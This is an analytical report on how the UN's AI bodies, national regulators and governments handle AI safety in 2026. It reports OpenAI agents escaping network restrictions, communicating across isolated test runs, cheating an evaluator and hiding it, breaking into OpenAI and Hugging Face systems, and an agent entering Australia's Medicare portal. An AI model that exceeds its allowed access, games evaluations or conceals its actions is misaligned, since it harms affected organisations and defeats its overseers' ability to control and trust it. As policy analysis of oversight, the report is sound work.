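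The Panel also compared private and downloadable models. A company that keeps its model private can limit misuse, although the Panel rates these efforts as "currently insufficient". Once a company lets people download a model, it can do almost nothing about misuse, because users can remove the safeguards. But downloadable models let a country keep sensitive data at home, and no foreign supplier can cut off access. The Panel does not recommend either approach.

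Elsewhere, the panel's members went beyond describing the evidence. They wrote that AI agents are a change that "demands action", and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, though they did not specify exactly what parliaments should enact.

### Disagreements and gaps

Most of the disagreement the report records is between published studies. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel takes this as evidence that institutions shape the effects of AI. But the American figure covers only one age group, so some of the difference may come from whom the researchers studied.

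Disagreement between members is harder to find. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, object to this in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, because documenting scientific disagreement is part of the Panel's task. They want the Panel to print competing views with the reasons for each, and to state how confident it is in its findings.

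The Panel is more open about gaps in the research. It could not draw confident conclusions on:

- whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up across an economy, and what will happen to jobs
- how far AI increases the risk of chemical or biological attacks by groups other than states
- the full environmental cost of AI and the effects of its supply chain
- whether existing governance instruments work
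- how people's use of AI affects society over time.

Members also considered the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse outside their civilian remit, although the same general-purpose model could help a soldier or a civilian.

### The brief on AI agents

The Panel can publish a thematic brief whenever it considers one necessary. In July it listed possible subjects, including the environment, child safety and governance instruments. The first two briefs instead covered AI agents, in September 2026, and capacity-building, in November.

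*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, covers events at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, between May and July 2026. During cybersecurity training and tests, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions and communicated between test runs that were supposed to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person directed the individual steps.

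Members relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR and wider research. They defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI's agents did stop, but the Panel concluded that this does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or how soon one might happen.

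In the brief, members reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle risk, through measures such as incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. They made no recommendations, but noted that no single company or country sees enough AI incidents to recognise every pattern. This is probably the brief's best argument for international work, because even a well-funded national regulator would have this problem.

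The accompanying press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), has a more alarmed tone. It says the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling". It says the immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, while the graver concern is that current training methods can give agents goals of their own.

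In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticise the Panel for treating a company's failure of security and oversight as a technical mystery about the model. They think the agents did what their developers had built them to do, and that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of a fixed goal, few legitimate options and weak rules. They also object to phrases that attribute motives to the agents, and believe legal liability already gives sufficient grounds to act.

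The two accounts of the cause are closer than the criticism suggests. Training a system so that it pursues a goal through harmful shortcuts is much of what researchers mean by misalignment, and the brief attributes the behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment. The dispute is mainly over remedies. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it usually applies after the damage is done. The Panel also points out that courts could struggle to establish causation and that one firm might be unable to cover very large losses. The critics have a stronger case on language. The brief includes a warning that words such as "try" do not imply a humanlike mind, but in one place it describes agents as having "willingly" taken a risk to benefit their group.

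### Two other ways to organise scientific advice

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known body of this kind. Its experts assess the science, while governments help to set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio also chairs the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, which has a looser connection with governments than the IPCC does. The report describes an advisory panel whose members, nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union, advise the chair on content.

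| | UN Panel | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 40 individuals appointed by the General Assembly | Member states, with experts who write the reports | Experts under a chair, with an advisory panel of nominees |
| Governments' role in the text | None | Approve the summary line by line | Nominees advise the chair |
| Pace | Yearly, with briefs in between | Six to seven years per cycle | Editions in 2025 and 2026 |
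| Who sets the procedures | The Panel itself | All member states together | Outside the UN's control |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI | Climate change | Safety of advanced AI |

A seven-year cycle would be too slow to be useful for AI, because systems' test scores can change completely in one or two years. Line-by-line approval would also have let the United States, which opposed the Panel's creation in its present form, delay every sentence. Without that approval, however, no government has accepted the Panel's findings. Ministers can therefore ignore a Panel report they dislike, whereas they would find it awkward to reject the science in an IPCC summary they had approved.

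One proposal would have combined the two approaches. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a submission from Oxford, suggested an advisory council that would aim to approve each report by consensus but could approve it by a two-thirds majority. Each change to the wording would have needed the same majority. A single government could not have blocked a report, but politics could still have influenced the text.

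Fast publication also leaves less time for checking, whereas the IPCC's long cycle allows extensive review of its drafts. Oweke notes that the thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the Panel released the September brief as an "advance unedited version".

### Does the Panel duplicate other work?

In its *FAQ*, the Panel calls itself the first global scientific body devoted entirely to AI and says it fills a gap no existing body addresses. That is too strong, because the International AI Safety Report already examines the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The Panel's preliminary report repeatedly cites the 2026 edition, including in a passage on the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on weak evidence or risk waiting until it is too late.

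The Panel's report and the safety report overlap most on testing, safeguards and loss of control. They overlap much less on farming, education, culture and the economics of developing countries, which take up a large part of the Panel's report. The Panel also has a formal place in a process open to all 193 UN members, while only 30 countries have nominees on the safety report's advisory panel. For a government outside those 30, inclusion may matter more than whether some of the findings are new.

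Having Bengio chair both projects should make it easier to avoid contradictions and wasted effort, but it also makes agreement between them weaker evidence than if independent teams had reached it. The Panel could reduce duplication by relying on the safety report for technical risks and spending its own time on subjects and regions that other assessments neglect. Its November brief on capacity-building fits this division better than the one on AI agents.

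### Is the Panel political?

The Panel cannot set rules or enforce standards, so the American charge of overreach does not match its powers. The concern about authoritarian influence is more serious, since governments nominated candidates and member states voted on the list. But two Chinese members and one Russian cannot control a group of 40, and the preliminary report contains material that authoritarian governments would probably not welcome. It warns about mass surveillance and cites a study of 37 countries in which language models assessed countries with tighter control of the media more favourably.

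The United States had better grounds to complain about transparency. The UN published its selection criteria and the number of applicants, but neither explains why the reviewers preferred these 40 people to more than 2,500 others.

The Panel also has an institutional bias. Its report assumes that the UN is the "foremost global forum" for risks of this scale, and suggests a UN platform as one promising place for continuous talks between governments, scientists and AI developers. These are a UN body's views about the UN's role, not scientific findings.

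Influence from industry and donors is another concern. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology wealth, supported the Panel's work with money or in kind. The report names these donors but gives no amounts or conditions, and it includes no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel. Virginia Dignum, one of Tucker's co-authors, sat on the Advisory Body that recommended creating the Panel.

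In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. These ties do not prove that anyone changed a finding, and the September brief was unflattering to OpenAI. But without itemised public declarations, outsiders cannot judge which interests matter.

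Tucker and colleagues also criticize the Panel's attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which they say reflects the research interests of its most prominent members. The subject of the first brief gives this some support, although the preliminary report covers discrimination, languages and children's safety at length. Their claim that the Panel dismisses existing regulation is less persuasive, because the members wrote that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them.

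Their objection to the evidence is stronger. The Panel warns against relying on developers to assess their own systems, yet it repeats developers' own figures, such as the claim that AI generates 75 per cent of their new code. It had few alternatives, because outsiders often cannot measure what happens inside a company. It could still have identified which figures came from the industry and explained how much weight it gave them.

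To manage conflicts of interest, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues favour publishing Panel members' declarations in full and having a committee that can exclude members from work where they have a conflict. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular report. They think member states and the Secretariat would have to arrange these changes, but the Panel could decide on its own to publish how it reaches conclusions and handles minority views before the full report in 2027.

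## Who regulates AI companies: national authorities and the UN

The Panel can point out that AI companies mostly test their own models, but only a public authority with legal powers can make them hand over the results. Several governments had such authorities by December 2026, though their powers differ widely. None of the three UN bodies has similar powers.

### Five powers compared

The table covers the European Commission's AI Office, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Republic of Korea's science ministry and the US federal agencies. It leaves out powers that apply to only one industry, such as medical devices.

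| Body and main law | Demand documents | Require incident reports | Test models | Fine a company | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office: AI Act (2024) | Yes | Yes, for the most powerful models | Yes | Yes, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled; no advance licence |
| US federal agencies: mainly the Federal Trade Commission Act | Yes, in an investigation | No general duty | Only if the developer agrees | Mainly for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule | No licence; a court can halt unlawful practices |
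| CAC: generative AI measures (2023), Cybersecurity Law | Yes | Yes, for significant cybersecurity incidents | Yes, for many public services | Yes, up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) | Yes, for many public services |
| Korean science ministry: AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | Yes | No fixed duty | No; developers submit their own assessments | Yes, up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | Can order a company to end a violation |
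| The Office: General Assembly decision | No | No | No | No | No |
| The Dialogue: resolution 79/325 | No | No | No | No | No |
| The Panel: resolution 79/325 | No | No | No | No | No |

The EU has the broadest set of powers over frontier AI. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. If a company's documents do not show whether it is complying, the AI Office can demand access to the model and bring in independent experts. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to use its powers. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, by 16 months.

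The United States has no general AI regulator. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, can compel companies to produce documents and executives to testify. It used both powers on AI companies in October 2026 (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*; Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Model testing is voluntary. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before a release and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not specify what officials should evaluate during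 that period.

The federal government can apparently still restrict a model's sale abroad without an AI licensing law, as the same article lists a July 2026 commentary on the Trump administration's "embargo on Anthropic's latest models". Some states have gone further. California has required large frontier developers to report certain incidents since January 2026, and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

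China has the firmest control over which AI services reach the public. Before launching a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC can question the company about its training data, suspend the service and have foreign services blocked. But its assessments mostly cover political and other forbidden content, so approval is weak evidence that an AI agent will obey its instructions.

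Korea's law is milder. Its safety requirements apply only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A $20,000 fine would not deter a large developer, but an order to end a violation might.

These laws are weakest where a company uses a model only internally. The Chinese measures do not apply to research that stays out of public use, and the EU's AI Act exempts the development and testing of a model before it goes on the market. It is unsettled how far the EU exemption covers an internal agent built on the same technology as a commercial product. This gap matters because the agent that entered the Australian portal was internal.

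### Why the UN bodies have none of these powers

A regulator's power to demand documents comes from a parliament or government that can enforce it through courts, fines and police. The UN has no such authority inside its member states. Article 2 of the UN Charter recognises the "sovereign equality" of members and bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except when the Security Council enforces its decisions on peace and security. The amendment Russia proposed to the Pact in 2024 largely repeated this rule, so the governments that voted not to consider it still had the Charter's protection.

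Governments also chose not to give the UN bodies a regulatory role. The Compact commits them only to "promote" human oversight, and resolution 79/325 limits the Dialogue to discussion and the Panel to non-prescriptive reports. A developer could therefore refuse to discuss an incident with the Panel without breaking any rule.

A third obstacle would remain even if governments wrote a stronger text, because AI companies are not members of the UN and do not become parties to its agreements. A company can endorse the Compact, but a regulator cannot enforce that endorsement as law. Treaties normally affect companies indirectly. A state joins a treaty, passes a law to carry out its obligations, and applies that law to firms within its jurisdiction. This is how the Council of Europe's AI convention would affect a private developer. American, European or other national authorities would probably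 also have to enforce any UN rule for OpenAI.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*.

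**From 19 June to 12 August**, no authority acted because none knew of the incident. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of agent runs. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, might have found the intrusion in its own systems, but it learned of it from OpenAI. American officials could have examined OpenAI's monitoring only with its consent or as part of an investigation. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and could then have asked how OpenAI supervised its agents, at least for models sold in Europe. The UN's Panel could have given only general advice on how to monitor agents well, and it had no means of checking whether OpenAI followed it.

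From 12 August to 10 September, OpenAI knew about the breach and did not tell the Australian government. It probably had no legal duty to. Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 created a duty to report ransomware, according to the Department of Home Affairs, but this was not a ransomware attack. The Privacy Act's duty to notify people of data breaches concerns personal information and falls on the organisation that holds it. Services Australia had already acknowledged that it cannot compel third parties to share information when a breach affects credentials it issues, such as Medicare numbers, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

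California's reporting law would probably not have helped either, because it mostly covers incidents that cause death or injury, or that show a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, are expected to file a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. It is doubtful whether this breach was serious enough to qualify, or whether the code covered an internal agent. A report would have gone to the EU authorities, with no guarantee that anyone would pass it on to the Australian government. No UN body had a system for receiving such a report.

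Part of the delay from 10 to 19 September occurred within the Australian government. OpenAI sent its warning to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff noticed it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

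OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told members of parliament that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. In retrospect, he thought they should have gone directly to government officials (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The UN could help at little cost by publishing a directory of the officials in each country who handle AI incidents. UN members have had a similar directory for cyber incidents since 2024, but it connects governments with each other, not with companies.

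News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI had not recorded the breach for up to 54 of those days, and then knew about it for at least 29 days without reporting it. The Australian government had the warning for the last nine days. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach as soon as it discovered it, the delay would have been roughly a month shorter. Shortening the rest of the delay would have required better monitoring at OpenAI and a better way of handling warnings within the government.

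After the disclosure, Albanese announced an inquiry that would consider criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The law firm Sparke Helmore, in an article on earlier incidents, explained that prosecutors under Australia's Criminal Code must prove that a person intended the unauthorised access, which is difficult if a model acted outside its instructions. In November it was still unclear whether the breach had violated any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

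Australia's parliament depended on AI companies' cooperation to question them. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to send executives to a Senate hearing on 1 October, citing short notice, but appeared before a joint committee five days later. The Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, thought AI companies were overlooking rules that already applied to them, especially on cybersecurity.

The United States has more direct authority over OpenAI, and federal prosecutors could consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, though lawyers disagree about how well it fits. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) argues that rogue-agent incidents support liability under the Act, whether the blame lies with the AI or its developers, and notes that Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize computer crimes involving AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor, doubts that a criminal case would succeed, because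 the company would have to be at least reckless (Tech Policy Lab, *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says*, 2026). Both were commenting in August on other incidents, but the question of intent is the same.

The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents amid growing public concern about frontier models, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation concerns consumer protection, so it may produce evidence about OpenAI's safeguards without addressing Australia's complaint. The EU's AI Office could request documents if the breach revealed a risk in a model on the European market, but no EU action over the breach is publicly known.

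The Panel released its brief on OpenAI's agents as the General Assembly opened in September, shortly before Albanese made the Medicare breach public. On the day of his announcement, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The timing of the brief shows how relying on published information limits the Panel, which was assessing a series of incidents at one company without the power to ask for a complete list.

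In November, the Australian government moved to fill some of the country's legal gaps by accepting all 18 recommendations of its review and announcing a new AI safety regulator. Legislation is expected in 2027. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that developers of frontier AI would have to maintain security controls, publish safety frameworks, accept independent evaluations and report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, and the regulator could impose penalties, which the government has not yet specified.

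The proposed standards are firmer than the review, whose third recommendation only asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a harmful model and does not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This would make the difficulty of proving intent less of an obstacle, because prosecutors could focus on the company's precautions. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the professional body for Australian technology workers asked where the government would find enough qualified people to test models and investigate incidents. A UN discussion could help Australia compare its draft rules with those of other countries, but it could not provide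 the investigators or the legal authority.

### What interoperability would mean in practice

Interoperability, a goal of both the Compact and resolution 79/325, means making national rules compatible enough that complying with one country's rules helps a company comply with another's. EJIL: Talk! describes the Dialogue as a place where governments can compare and debate their approaches and, where appropriate, make them interoperable, without replacing other processes.

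Incident reporting in the EU and California illustrates what this would take. Suppose a frontier developer with customers in both places discovers that its agent has broken into another organisation's computers without causing any deaths or injuries.

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | AI Act, with details in the code of practice | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |
| Usual deadline | First report within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days after discovery |
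| Most urgent deadline | 2 days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours, for imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Is this incident covered? | Probably, if the breach is serious and the model is within the Act's scope | Probably not, unless the agent also deceived its developer in a way that points to catastrophic risk |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

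The simplest improvement would be a common form. A company could describe the model, the harm and its response once, then send the form to both authorities. Neither government would have to change its deadlines or definitions, but the company's lawyers would still have to decide whether each law applied.

A common definition of a reportable incident would be more useful but harder to agree on. Either California would have to cover more incidents that cause no physical injury, or the EU would have to accept fewer reports. Officials who want early warning of dangerous behaviour would have good reason to resist the second option.

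The most ambitious version is mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts a report made under another's law. California already allows a limited form of this. Its emergency office can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent, so that a developer that follows it also satisfies the state's requirement. The provision does not cover foreign law. A similar clause for the EU's rules could save a company from reporting twice, but California would need assurance that it would receive the information too.

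Confidentiality would also make it difficult to share incident reports. They can contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, so authorities need legal permission and secure channels to share them. The Dialogue could help officials compare definitions and draft a shared form, but regulators would have to exchange the reports directly with each other.

The Medicare case also shows a weakness in designing interoperability mainly for companies. EU and Californian reports go to the authorities that supervise the developer, but the victim may be a government elsewhere. A compatible system should therefore include a duty to warn the affected country. Australia could write this duty into its new law, but it would be more useful in the laws of the places where developers are based or supervised. A country with no AI regulator may receive no warning except one forwarded by EU or Californian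 authorities.

The EU and Korea also cannot simply divide the work of testing models, because a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold and below Korea's. If Australia adopted the EU's categories, it could accept some of the evidence that developers already prepare for the AI Office. But it would also inherit any mistakes in those categories, and it would still need its own experts to judge whether the evidence was good enough.

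### Does UN guidance shape law where there is no AI regulator?

Supporters of the UN process can argue that its influence will be greatest in countries without an AI regulator. A ministry with few specialists can use a UN text as a starting point, and may find it easier to defend in parliament than a law modelled on one from a single foreign power.

Non-binding UN texts have influenced national legislation that the UN had no power to order. In 1996 the UN's commission on international trade law produced a non-binding model law on electronic commerce, and more than 80 states have since passed legislation based on it or influenced by it. On AI, Chile assessed its readiness using UNESCO's method, then introduced an AI bill in 2024 that drew on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

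These examples support the Compact less than they first seem to. The model law consists of articles that a parliament can adopt with a few changes. The Compact has no definition of a frontier model, no reporting deadline and no penalty, so a legislator would have to find those elsewhere. The Panel does not supply them either. Tanner and colleagues report that its co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence.

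Chile's bill shows that the missing details may come from the EU's AI Act. Much like the Act, it sorts AI systems by level of risk, from unacceptable uses to those with no evident risk. UNESCO's guidance may have encouraged Chile to legislate and influenced the bill's principles, but the bill's structure draws more on the Act. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer laws that resemble the EU's, which they already have to follow.

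Australia is also evidence against the claim. Until November 2026 it had dealt with AI mainly through existing departments and regulators. *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes separate reviews of copyright, healthcare and medical devices. Australia had joined the consensus on the Compact and resolution 79/325, but it announced a dedicated regulator only after the Medicare breach. But Australia is a rich country with experienced regulators, so its example is weak evidence of how a smaller government would use UN advice.

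The Office's proposed templates for national plans could affect such governments more than the Compact does, particularly if they included draft legal clauses on incident reporting and access for evaluators. A good test would be whether a government adopts a clause from UN guidance, funds an authority to enforce it, and applies it to a company. For now, the clearest evidence of UN influence on AI law is in the principles that laws adopt and in governments' decisions to legislate.

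## What governments want from the UN on AI, and how they have voted

The UN can take on a larger role in AI only if governments agree, and they want different things from it. The United States rejects global governance of AI, China wants the UN at the centre of it, and many developing countries put access to the technology first.

In the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 delegations raised AI, compared with five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights. But this count would not distinguish a delegation that asked for strict global rules from one that rejected them.

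### The United States

The United States argues that AI will bring enormous economic growth, that private companies built it, and that international control would hold it back. President Donald Trump told the Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". He rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and said the US Department of Justice would watch the technology closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

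American officials had set out this position more fully in June, at a summit of Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, argued that countries do not need to build every part of the technology at home. He said they should make it easy for companies and researchers to work, then specialise and trade with trusted partners, an approach he called "innovation sovereignty". His colleague Christopher Landau dismissed the "myth" of global AI governance developing in the UN or in China's new AI organisation, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

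This argument has some force because a small country may gain more from a supplier that will sell it a better model next year than from a UN text, and 193 governments would struggle to keep detailed rules up to date. The United States also has a lot to protect. Three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters is American, so a common safety baseline would mostly affect American companies, and their competitors' governments would help write it. The argument is weaker for harm that crosses borders. The Department of Justice can investigate OpenAI, but Australia had no say in how closely anyone monitored the agent that entered its Medicare portal.

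The American position has changed quickly. In the table below, the votes on military AI come from the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Details of the Security Council meeting come from Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), and the vote on digital technology comes from a United Nations record (2025).

| Date | What the United States did |
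|---|---|
| March 2024 | Led the Assembly's first resolution on AI |
| 2024 | Voted for a resolution on military AI |
| December 2024 | Convened the Security Council's second formal meeting on AI |
| August 2025 | Let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote |
| 2025 | Voted against a similar resolution on military AI, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia |
| 2025 | Voted against a Second Committee text on digital technology, with Argentina |
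| February 2026 | Voted against the list of Panel members, with Paraguay |
| September 2026 | Rejected global control of AI in Trump's Assembly speech |
| November 2026 | Voted against Russia's draft on AI governance, with 56 other states |

Trump's return to office in January 2025 explains most of the change. American diplomats said they voted as they did on the 2025 military AI resolution because they feared it would start the world down a path towards "a global governance regime". On this reasoning, even a modest text is a problem if it could lead to a stronger one, so other governments cannot count on winning American support in later negotiations by weakening their wording.

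The White House is isolated in how it talks about AI safety, but it has many partners for agreements on trade and supply chains. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI opportunity at the June summit. The United States also has a narrow arrangement with China on AI incidents.

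### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China argues that every country should have a voice on AI because it affects them all, and that the UN is the only place where they all have one. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the Chinese hosts issued a statement supporting a central role for the UN and backing both the Dialogue and the Panel. They also called for AI to remain under human control at all times and for the world's leading AI companies to proceed "with prudence", according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

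China stands to gain from this position. It often works with the Group of 77 at the UN, and a universal forum gives it a place to object when the United States restricts access to chips or models. Many of the companies it asks to be prudent are American. Supporting UN oversight also carries little risk for China while American opposition keeps the UN from getting oversight powers. China would show more commitment by offering to let outside experts test its own frontier models, but the Shanghai statement does not offer this.

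At the same conference, 29 countries including China signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is to be based in Shanghai and open to any country. Its purpose is to narrow the AI gap between rich and poor countries by helping governments of the global South develop, use and govern the technology. Its principles include respect for the UN Charter, national sovereignty and the "diversity of civilizations".

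The new organisation is outside the UN. In the statement, its founders promise only to keep in touch with other international organisations and explore "appropriate forms of cooperation". They do not mention reporting to the General Assembly or taking on tasks from the Dialogue. Guterres attended the conference, but his attendance created no formal link.

Tanner and colleagues see in the Chinese-led body an ambition to build an alternative structure for AI governance. So far it overlaps with the UN mainly in capacity-building, where it could move faster because it does not need the consent of governments that stay out. It is less obviously a rival on safety, because an organisation founded on respect for sovereignty is unlikely to inspect its members' AI companies, and its 29 founders make up about 15 per cent of the UN's membership.

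Other governments do not have to choose between the two powers. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, and its president attended the Shanghai conference in July. The European Union, Costa Rica and El Salvador also joined Pax Silica, although a Costa Rican ambassador had helped negotiate resolution 79/325 and a Salvadoran ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue.

### The Group of 77 and India

Developing countries argue that their people already use AI systems that their governments cannot inspect or adapt, and that foreign companies and a few rich states make the decisions. They want affordable training, computing power and technology, and a say in writing the rules. The UN suits them because they hold most of the votes in the General Assembly. It also gives countries without an AI industry their best chance to link requests for funding to discussions about safety.

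Members of the Group of 77 differ more than their joint statements suggest. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for regulation of AI and large technology companies in his Assembly speech in September, and warned against technology without rules or ethical limits. His position is much closer to the European one than to a request for computing power.

India belongs to the group but has more options than most of its members. France invited it as a partner country to the G7 summit in June 2026, where the AI discussions covered supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. India can therefore pursue development goals through the UN and discuss frontier AI with the richest countries elsewhere. It has less reason than a small state to insist that every AI question go through the General Assembly, and less reason to oppose a UN process that gives it influence with other developing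 countries.

### The European Union, the United Kingdom and Russia

The European Union (EU) already has binding rules for frontier AI, so its companies face costs that some competitors avoid. Compatible rules elsewhere would reduce that disadvantage, and independent scientific findings would help the EU defend its law against the charge that it regulates out of fear. These interests fit its representative's call in Geneva for a credible scientific baseline and no race to the bottom.

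The United Kingdom has no comparable AI law, but it has a well-funded testing institute and a record of bringing other governments together. It convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. In September 2026, according to Xinhua's Chinese service, the British foreign secretary told the Council that governments must ensure AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and that people would enjoy AI's full benefits only with proper regulation. A UN process that relied on technical evidence would make British expertise more valuable.

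Russia wants governments to run the discussion and each state to set its own controls. It also wants wider access to technology. Its diplomats say AI must not become a monopoly of selected states or companies, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Many countries that depend on foreign suppliers could sincerely share that view. Russia also gains politically by taking up their cause, because it can then present a dispute with Western governments as one between a small group and the majority.

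### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France chaired the Security Council in September 2026 and held a ministerial meeting on frontier AI during the General Assembly's busiest week. A French diplomatic source had announced the plan on 14 September, amid growing concern about the most advanced systems, according to Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l'ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026).

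France had to explain why the Council, which deals with peace and security, should take up AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. There had also been a concrete case that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions over five days, by Hugging Face's count.

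Four invited speakers briefed the Council:

- **Yoshua Bengio**, co-chair of the Panel, said the agents' behaviour that summer would have been criminal if a human had done the same. He said AI companies "admit their products pose catastrophic risks, yet offer no convincing technical solutions", and that they could slow down if they chose to. He called for licences for frontier AI, a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents.
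- **Sam Altman**, head of OpenAI, said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. He wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share warnings.
- **Dario Amodei**, head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for ways for states to verify each other's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying others of serious incidents.
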